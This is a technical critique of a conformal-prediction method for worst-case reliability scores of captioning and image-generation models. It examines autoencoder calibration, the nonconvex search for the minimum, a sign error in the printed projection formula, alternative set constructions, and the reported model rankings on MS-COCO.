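| 0.001 | 0.8953 | 0.8915 | 232.7 |
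| 0.0001 | 0.8908 | 0.8832 | 213.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.8945 | 0.8895 | 249.4 |

At a KL weight of 0.1, the decoded set contains almost every output and is more than four times as large as at 0.001. This may be because a high KL weight makes the encoder return a wide distribution for each output. If CReL calibrates with random draws from these distributions, the latent region must widen to cover the added randomness, which makes the decoded set too large.

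A weight of 0.0001 gives the smallest area, but the output coverage of 0.8832 is 2.5 standard deviations below the target. Gao and colleagues chose 0.001 as a compromise between coverage and area, and also used it for captions and images. The best weight for two-dimensional outputs may not be the best for embeddings.

The choice of weight affects a worst-case score because 90% latent coverage can correspond to anywhere from 88% to 99% output coverage. If one target model's autoencoder behaved like the one with weight 0.01 and another's like the one with weight 0.001, the first model would get a larger prediction set and probably a lower score at the same nominal confidence level.

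#### A diffusion model in the latent space

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues added a small diffusion model to the autoencoder. It adds noise to a latent point and then removes it step by step. When the denoiser also received the input, output coverage rose from 0.9065 with 10 steps to 0.9883 with 50, and the area grew from 239 to 525. Without the input, coverage rose from 0.9203 to 0.9923 and the area from 271 to 542. Latent coverage stayed between 0.89 and 0.91 in both versions, so the additional steps enlarged the decoded sets unnecessarily.

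Gao and colleagues prefer the plain VAE because its regions are smaller, with an area of 232.7 at α = 0.1 against 239.1 for the diffusion version with 10 steps. But the VAE also has lower coverage, at 0.8915 against 0.9065. For a Gaussian cloud, that increase in coverage would require a 6.7% larger area, and the diffusion version's area is only 2.7% larger. At α = 0.02, the corresponding figures are 11% and 9%. The diffusion version might therefore be slightly more efficient at equal coverage, but the differences are small enough that the VAE's simplicity is a better reason to choose it than its smaller regions.

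#### Training for too short a time

The reconstruction assumption can fail even in two dimensions. Gao and colleagues calibrated CReL with versions of the autoencoder from different stages of training. The output coverage was 0.8468 after 5 epochs (passes through the training data), 0.8830 after 10, 0.8972 after 100, 0.8915 after 183 and 0.8955 after 300. The version from epoch 183 had the lowest loss.

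The shortfall after 5 epochs is about 8 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. The ranking argument holds for any encoder, so latent coverage would be unaffected and the lost coverage must come from the decoder. Gao and colleagues conclude that a properly trained autoencoder largely avoids this bias, which is true of this experiment. With captions, a larger latent space hardly reduces the loss, so the error there may be harder to remove.

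### Calibration time

Gao and colleagues compared how long CReL and the method of Feldman and colleagues took to calibrate on another synthetic dataset, which had 50 input coordinates, 20 output coordinates and 4,000 calibration points.

| Latent dimensions | CReL | Grid method of Feldman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.4 s | 116.6 s |
| 8 | 51.4 s | 433.3 s |
| 12 | 63.5 s | 122,795 s |

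The grid method represents the latent region by points at regular intervals, five along each axis. This gives 25 points in two dimensions, about 390,000 in eight, about 244 million in 12 and a 35-digit number in 50. In 12 dimensions, the grid method takes about 34 hours, while CReL takes about a minute.

CReL instead solves one quadratic programme per calibration point. The computation per iteration is proportional to the number of directions times the number of latent dimensions. At 12 dimensions, each calibration point takes 16 milliseconds on average.

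The comparison does not show that calibration in the output space has to be slow, because a grid is only one way to find the decoded point nearest to an actual output. An evaluator could instead use gradient descent inside the base region, starting from the output's own latent point. The search might miss the nearest point, but the coverage guarantee would still hold if the evaluator defined the distance as whatever the search returns and applied the same procedure to every output. This would require a few thousand short searches, which is feasible in 50 dimensions.

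Such a calibration would also remove the need to split α as in the repair above. If all vectors are scaled to length 1 and the returned distance for a new output is at most γ, then some decoded point of the base region lies within γ of that output. The minimum of a cosine metric over the decoded base region, minus γ, is therefore a valid floor. Experiments would be needed to tell whether this floor is higher than CReL's, and γ could easily be large in 768 dimensions.

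### Missing tests for captions and images

Gao and colleagues do not report coverage for the image and text tasks, in either the latent or the output space. Their paper, project page and conference slides give only the metric averages and reliability scores for these tasks. The evidence for coverage therefore comes entirely from two-dimensional synthetic outputs.

Checking the latent coverage would take little extra work. The evaluator would only have to count how many of the latent points in the roughly 2,025 test pairs lie within γ of their base regions. At a 90% target, the combined standard deviation from calibration and testing would be about 0.9 percentage points, so the check would detect a serious programming error or a violation of exchangeability.

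An evaluator would need to check separately whether the score is a valid lower bound for the actual outputs, because latent coverage would not measure this. They could count how often a test output's metric value is below the score for its input. If this happened for clearly more than 10% of the test pairs, the likely cause would be the reconstruction error or an incomplete search. A share close to zero would mean that the bound holds but is lower than necessary.

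## Searching the set for its worst member

Once calibration has fixed CReL's latent region $S^\gamma(x)$, computing the reliability score means solving

$$\min_{z\in S^{\gamma}(x)}\rho\big(\mathrm{Dec}(z),\text{ref}\big).$$

There is no formula for this minimum, so Gao and colleagues search for it numerically.

### Convex functions and false minima

A function $f$ is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points:

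$$f\big(tz+(1-t)z'\big)\le t f(z)+(1-t)f(z')\quad\text{for } 0\le t\le 1 .$$

When a function $f$ is convex on a convex set, every local minimum is a global minimum. If some point $z'$ in the set has a lower value of $f$ than the current point $z$, a small step from $z$ toward $z'$ stays in the set because the set is convex, and lowers $f$ because $f$ is convex. A search that can no longer improve by small steps has therefore found the global minimum.

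This argument requires both the set and the function to be convex. In the V-shaped set from before, suppose the metric is minus the height, the left arm reaches a height of 1, and the right arm reaches 0.8. A search that starts on the right arm climbs to its tip and stops at −0.8. To reach the −1 at the left tip, it would first have to go back down through the bottom of the V, where the metric is higher.

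A nonconvex metric causes the same problem on a convex set. Let the latent point be a single number $z$ between −1 and 2, let the decoder turn it into the vector $(1,z)$, and let the reference be $(1,0)$. The cosine between them is

$$\rho(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+z^2}} .$$

The graph peaks at 0 and slopes down to 0.71 at −1, the left end of the interval, and to 0.45 at the right end. A search that starts at −0.5 and always moves downhill stops at −1 and misses the true minimum at the right end.

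In their conference slides, Gao and colleagues list nonconvex prediction sets and nonconvex metrics among the obstacles to computing the score. Moving to the latent space makes the set convex, but the objective stays nonconvex because it now includes the decoder, a neural network. The decoder's hidden units leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.2, so each unit adds a kink. Hundreds of these kinks can create many local maxima and minima in 50 dimensions.

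Computing the score is a nonconvex optimization problem over a convex set, as Gao and colleagues say. The convexity of the set does not ensure that the problem is tractable, although they write that it does. Even minimizing a nonconvex quadratic function over a polyhedron is NP-hard, so no known method solves all such problems quickly. If the function curves downwards everywhere, its minimum is at a corner of the polyhedron. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, note that the number of corners can grow like $K^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $K$ bounding planes in $d$ dimensions. For CReL's 2,048 directions and 50 dimensions, this is about $10^{83}$.

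### Projected gradient descent

CReL's search has four steps.

1. Draw random starting points in the latent space, 50 for CLIP-SIM and BERT-SIM or 100 for DINO-SIM.
2. Decode each one, compute its metric value, and keep the point with the lowest value.
3. Move this point a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the metric rises fastest: $y=z-\eta\,\nabla f(z)$, where $f(z)$ is the metric value of the decoded point and $\eta$ is the step size.
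4. If $y$ is outside the calibrated region, replace it with the nearest point inside, its projection. Then repeat steps 3 and 4.

Convexity helps in step 4 because every point outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point in the set. A point halfway between the arms of a V-shaped set could have two nearest points.

The algorithm runs the descent only from the random start with the lowest value, which may lie in a valley that doesn't contain the lowest point. In the hill example, suppose the random starts are −0.9 and 0.5, with values of 0.74 and 0.89. The algorithm keeps −0.9 and ends at 0.71, but a descent from 0.5 would have reached 0.45. Running a descent from every start and keeping the lowest result would never give a higher value than the single descent, but the descents would take up to 50 times as much computation.

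### The projection formula and its sign

The calibrated region consists of all points within γ of the base region. Let $y$ be a point outside it and $y^*$ the nearest point of the base region, at a distance $D>\gamma$. The projection lies on the line from $y^*$ to $y$, at a distance γ from $y^*$:

$$\Pi(y)=y^*+\gamma\,\frac{y-y^*}{\|y-y^*\|} .$$

This point belongs to the calibrated region, and its distance from $y$ is $D-\gamma$. To see that no other member is closer, take any $z$ in the region. Some point $a$ of the base region lies within γ of it, so the triangle inequality gives

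$$\|y-z\|\ \ge\ \|y-a\|-\|a-z\|\ \ge\ D-\gamma .$$

For example, let the base region be the interval from −1 to 1, with γ = 0.5. The calibrated region then runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The point $y=3$ has $y^*=1$, and its projection is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Gao and colleagues print the formula with $y^*-y$ in place of $y-y^*$, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This point is in the region but is not the nearest one to 3. If the metric were $-z$, a search with steps of 0.3 that used the printed formula could go from 1.4 to 1.7, jump back to 0.5, and climb to 1.4 again, never settling at the minimum, 1.5. The mistake could only make the score too high, because every projected point belongs to the region.

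In 50 dimensions, the jump could be much larger. For the Gaussian cloud, calibration extends the radius from 1.28 to 7.95, so γ is 6.67. The correct projection is 7.95 from the centre, on the same side as $y$, but the printed formula gives a point 5.39 from the centre on the opposite side. A search that kept jumping like this would probably give erratic results, but the reported scores vary little between runs, which is weak evidence that the error is in the printed formula and not in the code. An evaluator can check an implementation by projecting a distant point and measuring how far the result is from the base region, which should be exactly γ.

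The main text of the paper also makes the smaller mistake of calling the search for $y^*$ a linear programme. It is the same quadratic programme as in calibration. A linear programme over the square from the calibration example always has a solution at a corner, but the point of the square nearest to (1.8, 0.2) is (1, 0.2), partway along a side. The wrong name does not affect the method.

### What "global convergence" means

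Gao and colleagues write that projected gradient descent has provable global convergence guarantees, citing a 2016 paper by Saeed Ghadimi and Guanghui Lan on gradient methods for nonconvex problems. In this literature, "global" means that the method approaches a stationary point wherever it starts, whereas a locally convergent method must start close to the solution.

A stationary point is one that a gradient step followed by a projection leaves unchanged:

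$$z=\Pi\big(z-\eta\,\nabla f(z)\big).$$

The global minimum satisfies this condition, but so do other points. In the hill example, −1 is stationary because a step to the left leaves the interval and the projection brings it back. The top of the hill at 0 is the worst possible answer, but it is also stationary because the gradient there is zero.

Results of this kind also assume that the gradient changes gradually. The gradient can jump at the kinks of CReL's decoder, so even convergence to a stationary point is not strictly guaranteed.

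### How an incomplete search invalidates the floor

Every point the search visits is in the region, so the lowest value it finds cannot be below the true minimum. If the search misses that minimum, the target model looks more reliable than it is.

In the hill example, suppose the model's outputs are spread evenly between −1 and 2. The set contains all of them, so none scores below the true minimum of 0.45. But a search that stops on the left returns 0.71, and a third of the outputs, those with $z$ above 1, score below that even though the set covers every output.

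CReL's region is probably so large that its true minimum is far lower than a valid floor has to be. In the 50-dimensional Gaussian example, the minimum is −7.95, but any value at or below −1.28 is a valid floor at the 90% level. A search that stopped at −3 would still give a valid floor, and a less pessimistic one. However, the theory doesn't guarantee that a search stops in this range, and the score from an incomplete search would depend partly on how hard the evaluator searched.

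### Evidence from repeated searches

Gao and colleagues varied the number of starting points for all eight captioning and image-generation models. They chose 50 or 100 because the scores generally fell as the number increased, then levelled off. When they repeated the computation ten times with 50 starting points for BLIP-base and CLIP-SIM at α = 0.1, the standard deviation of the score was 0.00027.

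If this score is an average over the roughly 2,025 test photographs, like the other model-level scores, the small standard deviation says little about individual searches. Independent errors largely cancel in an average. A standard deviation of 0.00027 for the average corresponds to

$$0.00027\times\sqrt{2025}\approx 0.012$$

for a single photograph. For the photograph of the baby with the toy, the scores of GIT-base and GIT-large are −0.0443 and −0.0435. If single searches vary by 0.012, a difference of 0.0008 means nothing.

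Averaging does not remove errors in the same direction. If each search stops 0.05 above its true minimum, the average is also 0.05 too high, and ten repetitions will give the same wrong number.

Repeated searches can miss the same valley because high-dimensional regions have so much volume near their edges. Within a 50-dimensional ball, a smaller ball with 80% of the radius fills only

$$0.8^{50}\approx 0.000014$$

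of the volume. If the deepest valley had this size and the starting points were uniformly distributed, the 500 starts of all ten runs together would have a 0.7% chance of including even one point in it. That point would also have to be the best of its 50 to be selected for the descent.

The levelling-off is weak evidence for a similar reason. If a metric falls steadily in one direction across the 50-dimensional ball, the best of 50 uniform starts is on average about 31% of the way from the centre to the minimum, and the best of 100 is about 34%. Doubling the number of starts therefore changes the selected point only slightly, so a descent from it will often end in the same local minimum.

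Real outputs could be better starting points for the search. CReL has latent points for about 30,000 captions from training the autoencoder. For a given photograph, an evaluator could take the points that lie in the calibrated region, decode them, and start from those with the lowest metric values. If any of them scored below the reported minimum, the original search must have missed the region's true minimum.

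### How to certify a minimum

More searches can only reduce the lowest value found. To know how far below it the true minimum might be, an evaluator needs a lower bound that holds for the entire region. One way to get this bound is to limit how quickly the metric can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its values at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

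For the hill function, $L$ is about 0.385. Divide the interval from −1 to 2 into three parts of length 1. No point is more than 0.5 from the middle of its part, so the metric can be at most 0.385 × 0.5 ≈ 0.192 below the value there:

| Part | Value at the middle | Lower bound for the part |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.894 | 0.702 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.894 | 0.702 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.555 | 0.362 |

The minimum is not 0.71, because the metric takes the value 0.555 in the third part. It also cannot lie in either of the first two parts, where the metric is at least 0.702. Splitting the third part in half gives a value of 0.625 and a lower bound of 0.528 for the left half, and a value of 0.496 and a lower bound of 0.400 for the right half. The left half can be ruled out too, because its lower bound of 0.528 is above 0.496. The minimum must therefore be between 0.400 and 0.496, and further splitting would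 narrow this range around 0.447.

This procedure is called branch and bound. It works well for small problems, but the number of parts can grow exponentially with the dimension. Halving a 50-dimensional box once along each axis gives about $10^{15}$ parts. Chen and colleagues use a solver of this type for a related problem, but only when there are few bounding planes and calibration examples.

Neural network verification offers tighter bounds than a single Lipschitz constant for the entire decoder. These methods take a region of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit can take. The ranges grow with every layer because the calculation partly ignores how the units depend on each other, so the final bound may be very loose. CReL's decoder is small enough to make verification worth trying, but the calibrated region may be too large for a useful result.

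Even a loose lower bound $b$ on the true minimum keeps the coverage guarantee, because any output with a metric value of at least the minimum also has a value of at least $b$. An evaluator could publish both the certified bound and the lowest value found, so readers can see how much uncertainty the search leaves.

### Making the metric linear

For the three cosine metrics, an evaluator can avoid the nonconvexity of the metric. Since all embeddings have length 1, the cosine between an output $y$ and a reference $b$ is the dot product

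$$\rho(y,b)=b\cdot y ,$$

which is linear in $y$ and therefore convex. A prediction set may also contain vectors of other lengths, for which the dot product is not a cosine. The minimum of the dot product over the set is still a valid floor, because the actual output has length 1 and the set contains it with probability at least 1 − α.

The only remaining difficulty in the output space is that the set is nonconvex. CReL moves this nonconvexity into the decoder, where it is harder to control.

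A linear decoder, such as the one in principal component analysis, would avoid both difficulties. If $\mathrm{Dec}(z)=Az+c$, the dot product is linear in $z$, and its minimum over the calibrated region is

$$\min_{z\in R(x)} b\cdot(Az+c)\ -\ \gamma\,\|A^\top b\| .$$

The first term is a linear programme, which a computer can solve exactly, and the second accounts for the margin γ. But a linear decoder cannot bend a disc into a V, and it would probably reconstruct outputs less accurately, so the correction δ for reconstruction error would matter more.

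### Balls around sampled outputs

A nonconvex set is also manageable if it consists of a few convex pieces. The minimum over the set is then the lowest of the minima over the pieces.

Probabilistic conformal prediction (PCP) constructs such a set from samples. For each calibration input, the evaluator draws $K$ outputs from the target model and measures the distance from one further output to the nearest of them. The radius $q$ is the conformal quantile of these distances. For a new input, the prediction set consists of balls of radius $q$ around $K$ new samples $c_1,\dots,c_K$.

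The dot product with a reference of length 1 can fall by at most $q$ between the centre of a ball and its edge. The worst-case score is therefore

$$\min_k\, b\cdot c_k\ -\ q ,$$

the lowest metric value among the samples minus the radius. For the three captions of the guitarist, with CLIP-SIM values of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.16, a radius of 0.2 gives a score of −0.04. This is the exact minimum of the dot product, without gradient descent or random starts.

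The main weakness is the radius. If the closest sampled caption typically has a cosine of 0.85 with the next one, their distance is $\sqrt{2\times0.15}\approx 0.55$, and the score for the guitarist falls to −0.39. Like the ball in the Gaussian example, the set allows the entire distance to point away from the reference, though this hardly ever happens with real captions.

PCP has two advantages over CReL for scoring a generative model. First, if the model always writes the same caption for a photograph, all distances are zero and the score is that caption's metric value, with no predictor errors to enlarge the set. Second, the worst ball is centred on a real output that an evaluator can look at. However, PCP needs more sampling. The captioning experiment has about 4,050 calibration and test inputs, and each would require 30 samples plus the output to be covered. The total would be about 126,000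 outputs, three times as many as CReL generated.

### Robust decisions over a union of balls

Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2023), in *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization*, use the same kind of set to make decisions, such as choosing a route for a vehicle when the weather is uncertain. They look for the decision $w$ whose worst cost over the prediction set is lowest:

$$\min_w\ \max_{c\in C(x)} f(w,c).$$

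For a given decision, the search finds the worst outcome in each ball separately and takes the worst of these. The search within each ball is a convex problem if the cost is concave in the uncertain outcome, meaning that minus the cost is convex. Scoring a model requires only this search, because there is no decision to choose.

Patel and colleagues show that the computation for the inner step grows in proportion to the number of balls, but the number of steps needed to find the best decision does not depend on how many balls there are. More samples usually make the set smaller, up to a point. Patel and colleagues therefore increase the number of samples, $K$, until the estimated volume hardly changes. They estimate the volume on data not used for calibration.

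They also limit how pessimistic the result can be. If the cost has Lipschitz constant $L$, then with probability at least 1 − α the worst-case cost exceeds the best cost achievable with knowledge of the outcome by at most $L$ times the diameter of the set. For a reliability score that uses the dot product, $L$ is 1, so whenever the set contains the actual output, the floor is at most one diameter below that output's metric value. This guarantee is useful for small sets, but a cosine has a range of only 2, so the bound is uninformative when the diameter is close to 2.

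### Fewer pieces from clusters

With 30 samples, PCP's set has 30 pieces. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* introduces CP4Gen, which groups the samples into clusters and draws one ellipsoid around each. An ellipsoid can be long in one direction and narrow in another, so it can follow correlations between coordinates that a ball ignores. Its minimum also has a formula for a linear metric. For an ellipsoid with centre $\mu$, covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and calibrated size $r$, it is

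$$b\cdot\mu-\sqrt{r\; b^\top\Sigma\, b} .$$

CP4Gen chooses the number of clusters that gives the smallest volume. On 13 of 21 datasets this was a single cluster, on seven it was between two and five, and on one, New York taxi destinations, it was 30. A selection shows how much the volume changed:

| Dataset | Pieces, PCP | Pieces, CP4Gen | Volume, PCP | Volume, CP4Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gaussian clusters | 30 | 5 | 1.48 | 0.97 |
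| Bicycle rentals | 30 | 1 | 147.2 | 120.9 |
| Medical spending (MEPS-21) | 30 | 1 | 32.04 | 31.16 |
| Taxi destinations | 30 | 30 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Part of CP4Gen's gain on the Gaussian clusters comes from its lower coverage, 88% against PCP's 90%. In another comparison, with 91% coverage, CP4Gen's volume was 1.08, still 27% below PCP's 1.48.

Too few clusters give large ellipsoids that include empty space between groups of outputs. Too many overfit the sample and increase the number of subproblems. The CP4Gen paper counts pieces partly because the time for convex optimization grows in proportion to their number. This growth matters for metrics that require an iterative search in every piece, but hardly matters for a cosine metric, since 30 balls need only 30 dot products.

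The experiments had outputs of at most four dimensions, after the researchers reduced a global rainfall map of 18,432 values to a few averages or to the values for two cities. Thirty samples are not enough to estimate a full covariance matrix for embeddings with 768 coordinates. For such cases, the paper suggests diagonal or other simplified matrices, which would lose some of the correlations.

CP4Gen's lower sensitivity to outliers may also be a disadvantage for a reliability score. If one of 30 sampled captions mentions a gun, PCP puts a ball around it and the score falls. CP4Gen may leave that caption outside a single ellipsoid around the guitar captions. Both sets can have 90% coverage, but only PCP's includes the failure the evaluator was looking for. However, PCP depends on that failure appearing in the sample. If the model mentions a gun in 3% of runs, 30 samples include such a caption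 only 60% of the time.

### Polyhedra shaped by the objective

Chen and colleagues keep the set in one convex piece and learn its shape from the decision problem. Their set is a polyhedron around a prediction $\hat f(x)$, containing every outcome $y$ for which

$$\max_{k}\ \big(w_k\cdot(y-\hat f(x))+b_k\big)\le r .$$

Each pair $w_k,b_k$ defines one side of the polyhedron. Training adjusts the sides to make the worst-case loss as low as possible at the required coverage, so the polyhedron becomes narrow in the directions where the loss rises quickly and can stay wide elsewhere. CReL's region is also based on half-spaces, but the metric influences them only through the encoder's training.

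Because the sides are fitted to the calibration data, the set tends to be too small for new data. Chen and colleagues therefore compute $r$ again on an independent dataset, which restores the coverage guarantee. With a linear loss, finding the worst member is a linear programme. Learning the sides is much harder, because the exact formulation needs a binary variable for every calibration example. For larger problems, Chen and colleagues replace these variables with a penalty based on the pinball loss and optimize it in small batches.

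For a reliability score that uses a dot product, the polyhedron needs to be narrow in the direction of the reference, which differs between photographs. A polyhedron with the same sides for every input cannot be narrow in all these directions. The evaluator could instead let one side depend on the input and place it at right angles to the reference. The minimum of the dot product would depend only on the position of this side, so the others could be dropped, leaving a half-space. Calibrating the position of the side would then amount to calibrating a lower bound on the metric value.

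## Scores of captioning and image-generation models

Gao and colleagues applied CReL to eight existing models, using 40,504 pairs of photographs and captions from the 2014 validation set of MS-COCO. They used 75% of the pairs to train the autoencoders, 15% to train the quantile networks, 5% for calibration and 5% for testing. They set α to 0.1 throughout, so each lower bound should hold for 90% of outputs.

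The four captioning models are the base and large versions of Salesforce's BLIP and Microsoft's GIT, which both came out in 2022. The four image-generation models are Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (SD3.5-L) from Stability AI, FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs, and Kandinsky-2.2. Kandinsky-2.2 dates from 2023 and the other three from 2024. Gao and colleagues give no scores for newer models, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for choosing a model today.

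### Average and worst-case results

The captioning models had these average metric values and average reliability scores, with ranks in parentheses:

| Model | CLIP-SIM, mean | CLIP-SIM, worst case | BERT-SIM, mean | BERT-SIM, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-base | 0.2330 (4) | 0.0070 (1) | 0.8349 (3) | 0.6335 (3) |
| BLIP-large | 0.2453 (3) | −0.0074 (4) | 0.8106 (4) | 0.5631 (4) |
| GIT-base | 0.2511 (2) | −0.0021 (2) | 0.8620 (2) | 0.6474 (1) |
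| GIT-large | 0.2550 (1) | −0.0043 (3) | 0.8649 (1) | 0.6459 (2) |

For the image generators, Gao and colleagues report:

| Model | CLIP-SIM, mean | CLIP-SIM, worst case | DINO-SIM, mean | DINO-SIM, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3-M | 0.2590 (3) | 0.0134 (1) | 0.4615 (1) | −0.1480 (4) |
| SD3.5-L | 0.2596 (2) | 0.0116 (2) | 0.4531 (2) | −0.1365 (1) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.2509 (4) | 0.0056 (4) | 0.4395 (4) | −0.1411 (3) |
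| Kandinsky-2.2 | 0.2603 (1) | 0.0062 (3) | 0.4407 (3) | −0.1404 (2) |

Among the captioning models, BLIP-base has the lowest mean CLIP-SIM score but the highest worst-case score. Among the four image generators, SD3-M has the highest mean DINO-SIM score but the lowest worst-case score. Under CLIP-SIM, SD3-M has the highest worst-case score, so whether it ranks as the most or least reliable generator depends on the metric.

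Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The correlation between the mean and worst-case rankings is −0.4 for captions under CLIP-SIM, 0.8 for captions under BERT-SIM, 0.2 for images under CLIP-SIM and −0.2 for images under DINO-SIM. The four values average 0.1, about as expected for unrelated rankings. In their conference slides, Gao and colleagues present such reversals as a benefit, because worst-case evaluation can overturn conclusions drawn from averages. But rankings also look unrelated when the differences between models are too small to measure.

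#### Explaining the rank changes by the spread of values

Gao and colleagues explain the rise of BLIP-base by plotting the CLIP-SIM values of individual captions. BLIP-base's values are more concentrated around the middle than GIT-large's, which they say leads to a higher worst case. They explain the fall of SD3-M under DINO-SIM in the same way. Many of its pictures closely resemble the real photograph, which raises the mean, but many others have very low values.

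However, these plots show one output per input, so they mix differences between inputs with variation between runs. If the prediction sets were perfect, differences between photographs alone would not lower the average floor, as with the two invented captioning models.

In practice, the spread across photographs can still enlarge CReL's regions because the quantile network makes errors. The explanation may therefore be correct, but the effect would depend on both the quantile network and the target model.

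The base versions of BLIP and GIT have higher floors than the large versions under both CLIP-SIM and BERT-SIM. This does not support Gao and colleagues' suggestion that lightweight models such as BLIP-base do better under CLIP-SIM, while GIT's larger capacity helps it under BERT-SIM.

### Comparing the floors with unrelated pairs

A worst-case CLIP-SIM of 0.007 sounds disastrous next to a mean of 0.233, and readers may take a cosine of 0 to mean "unrelated". Whether it does depends on the encoder. A useful baseline is the average similarity between each output and the references of all the other inputs. Let $a_i$ be the embeddings of the outputs and $b_j$ those of the references, all of length 1. The average over all combinations is then the dot product of the two mean vectors:

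$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_i\cdot b_j=\bar a\cdot\bar b .$$

This average includes the matched pairs, but with 2,025 test pairs they make up only 0.05% of the combinations.

#### DINO-SIM

DINO-SIM compares images with images, using the same encoder for both. If the generated pictures had the same distribution as the photographs, the mean vectors of the two sets would be equal in expectation and the baseline would be $\|\bar a\|^2$, which cannot be negative. For real generators the means differ slightly, but the baseline would be negative only if they were more than 90 degrees apart, which is very unlikely for models trained to imitate photographs.

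All four DINO-SIM floors, from −0.1480 to −0.1365, are therefore almost certainly below the average for unrelated pictures, so the worst vector in a typical prediction set resembles the photograph less than a random picture does on average. Individual random pictures can score lower. For vectors with uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, so a value of −0.14 would be almost four standard deviations below zero. Real DINOv2 embeddings probably vary more because they are not spread evenly across all directions.

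#### CLIP-SIM

The same argument does not work for CLIP-SIM because the images and captions have different mean vectors. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) examined the embeddings of MS-COCO validation images and captions before they were scaled to length 1. The images and captions lie on two separate shells, neither centred on the origin. For images, the mean vector's length was 0.94 times the embeddings' typical distance from the mean, and for captions it was 1.03 times.

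From these ratios, the average cosine between two random photographs should be roughly

$$\frac{0.94^2}{1+0.94^2}\approx 0.47,$$

and the average between two random captions about 0.51. For a photograph and a random caption, the average is about 0.49 times the cosine between the two mean vectors, which these ratios do not determine. Levi and Gilboa used the CLIP version ViT-B/32, while Gao and colleagues used ViT-L/14, so the numbers may also differ.

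CLIP's training does not set the baseline to 0 either, because it rewards a higher cosine for the correct pair than for mismatched pairs, and adding the same amount to every cosine would leave the loss unchanged. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced CLIP similarity as a captioning metric that needs no human references, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 because the raw values are small. In *Modest-Align* (2025), matched pairs from MS-COCO average 30.48 on a scaled version of the metric. If the scale factor is 100, the usual value for CLIP, this is a cosine of about 0.30. The captioning models' scores of 0.23 to 0.26 are thus fairly close to those of human captions, though the CLIP versions may differ.

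All eight CLIP-SIM floors seem likely to be below the average for mismatched pairs under ViT-L/14, because none is above 0.0134 and even poor captions score far above 0. For a photograph of a woman using a laptop on a bed, BLIP-base's caption, "a boy laying on a bed", scores 0.1917. Gao and colleagues do not report the average for mismatched pairs, but an evaluator could compute it in minutes from the existing embeddings.

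The low floors are probably due to the size of the prediction sets, as in the 50-dimensional Gaussian example. A mix-up of BERT and CLIP features in the captioning experiment could also produce cosines near 0, but the image generators have floors just as close to 0, and for those models Gao and colleagues specify CLIP for both images and texts.

The published examples also suggest that the floors are very cautious. For CLIP-SIM, they include eight photographs with four captions each, and all 32 captions score at least 0.17 above their floors. If the floors were as high as a 90% guarantee permits, about three of 32 randomly chosen captions would score below them. The examples were selected, so this is only rough evidence.

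#### BERT-SIM

The BERT-SIM floors are much higher, at 0.56 to 0.65, but unrelated texts also score high on this metric. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that sentence vectors from BERT-type models point in similar directions (anisotropy), so unrelated sentences have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.7. All four floors lie within that range, so a guarantee of 0.63 does not rule out a caption for a completely different photograph.

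The baseline depends on how one obtains the vector. For individual English words in BERT, *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found an average cosine of 0.34 between random pairs. Gao and colleagues use the vector of a special marker at the start of the caption as a summary of the whole text. *BERT-JEPA* (2026) describes the space of these summary vectors as collapsed, but it studied the related models RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, not BERT-base. *IsoScore* (2021) notes that the average cosine of random pairs depends heavily on the mean vector of the data, and cites a claim that this average can approach 1 for some language models.

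Two random MS-COCO captions probably resemble each other more than two random sentences do, because most are short descriptions of people or objects. In one example, BLIP-base wrote "A man is cleaning the street" where the human caption describes a man carrying two traffic lights. Its caption scored 0.8586 against the human one, which is above the model's mean. If random caption pairs average 0.7 or more, all the BERT-SIM floors are below the baseline too.

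Similarity is also unreliable in some regions of BERT's vector space. According to *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), sentence vectors can fall into poorly defined "holes" between the vectors of rare words. CReL's search moves through decoded vectors that may not belong to any caption, so it could well end in such a hole, where a low cosine is weak evidence of a difference in meaning.

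#### A baseline from shuffled pairs

Comparing a floor with an average is useful but slightly unfair, because a floor describes the low end of a distribution. An evaluator could instead pair each of the 2,025 test outputs with the references of the other 2,024 inputs, which gives about 4.1 million mismatched pairs. If a model's average floor is below the 10% quantile of these pairs' metric values, over 90% of the pairs would score above it. A model that ignored its input and returned another input's output could then meet the same floor. The floor would still be valid, but it would not show that the target model responds to its input.

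### Are the differences between models real?

The worst-case CLIP-SIM values differ by at most 0.0144 among the captioning models and 0.0078 among the image-generation models. Several sources of error could change these differences if the experiment were repeated, and Gao and colleagues did not measure most of them.

#### Test photographs and calibration data

The choice of test photographs probably matters little. In the eight published CLIP-SIM examples, the standard deviation of the floors is about 0.014 for BLIP-base and 0.030 for GIT-base. If the whole test set varies similarly, the standard errors of the averages are

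$$\frac{0.014}{\sqrt{2025}}\approx 0.0003\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.030}{\sqrt{2025}}\approx 0.0007 .$$

The difference of 0.0091 between the two models is about 12 times their combined standard error. GIT-base and GIT-large differ by only 0.0022, about 2.4 times their combined standard error.

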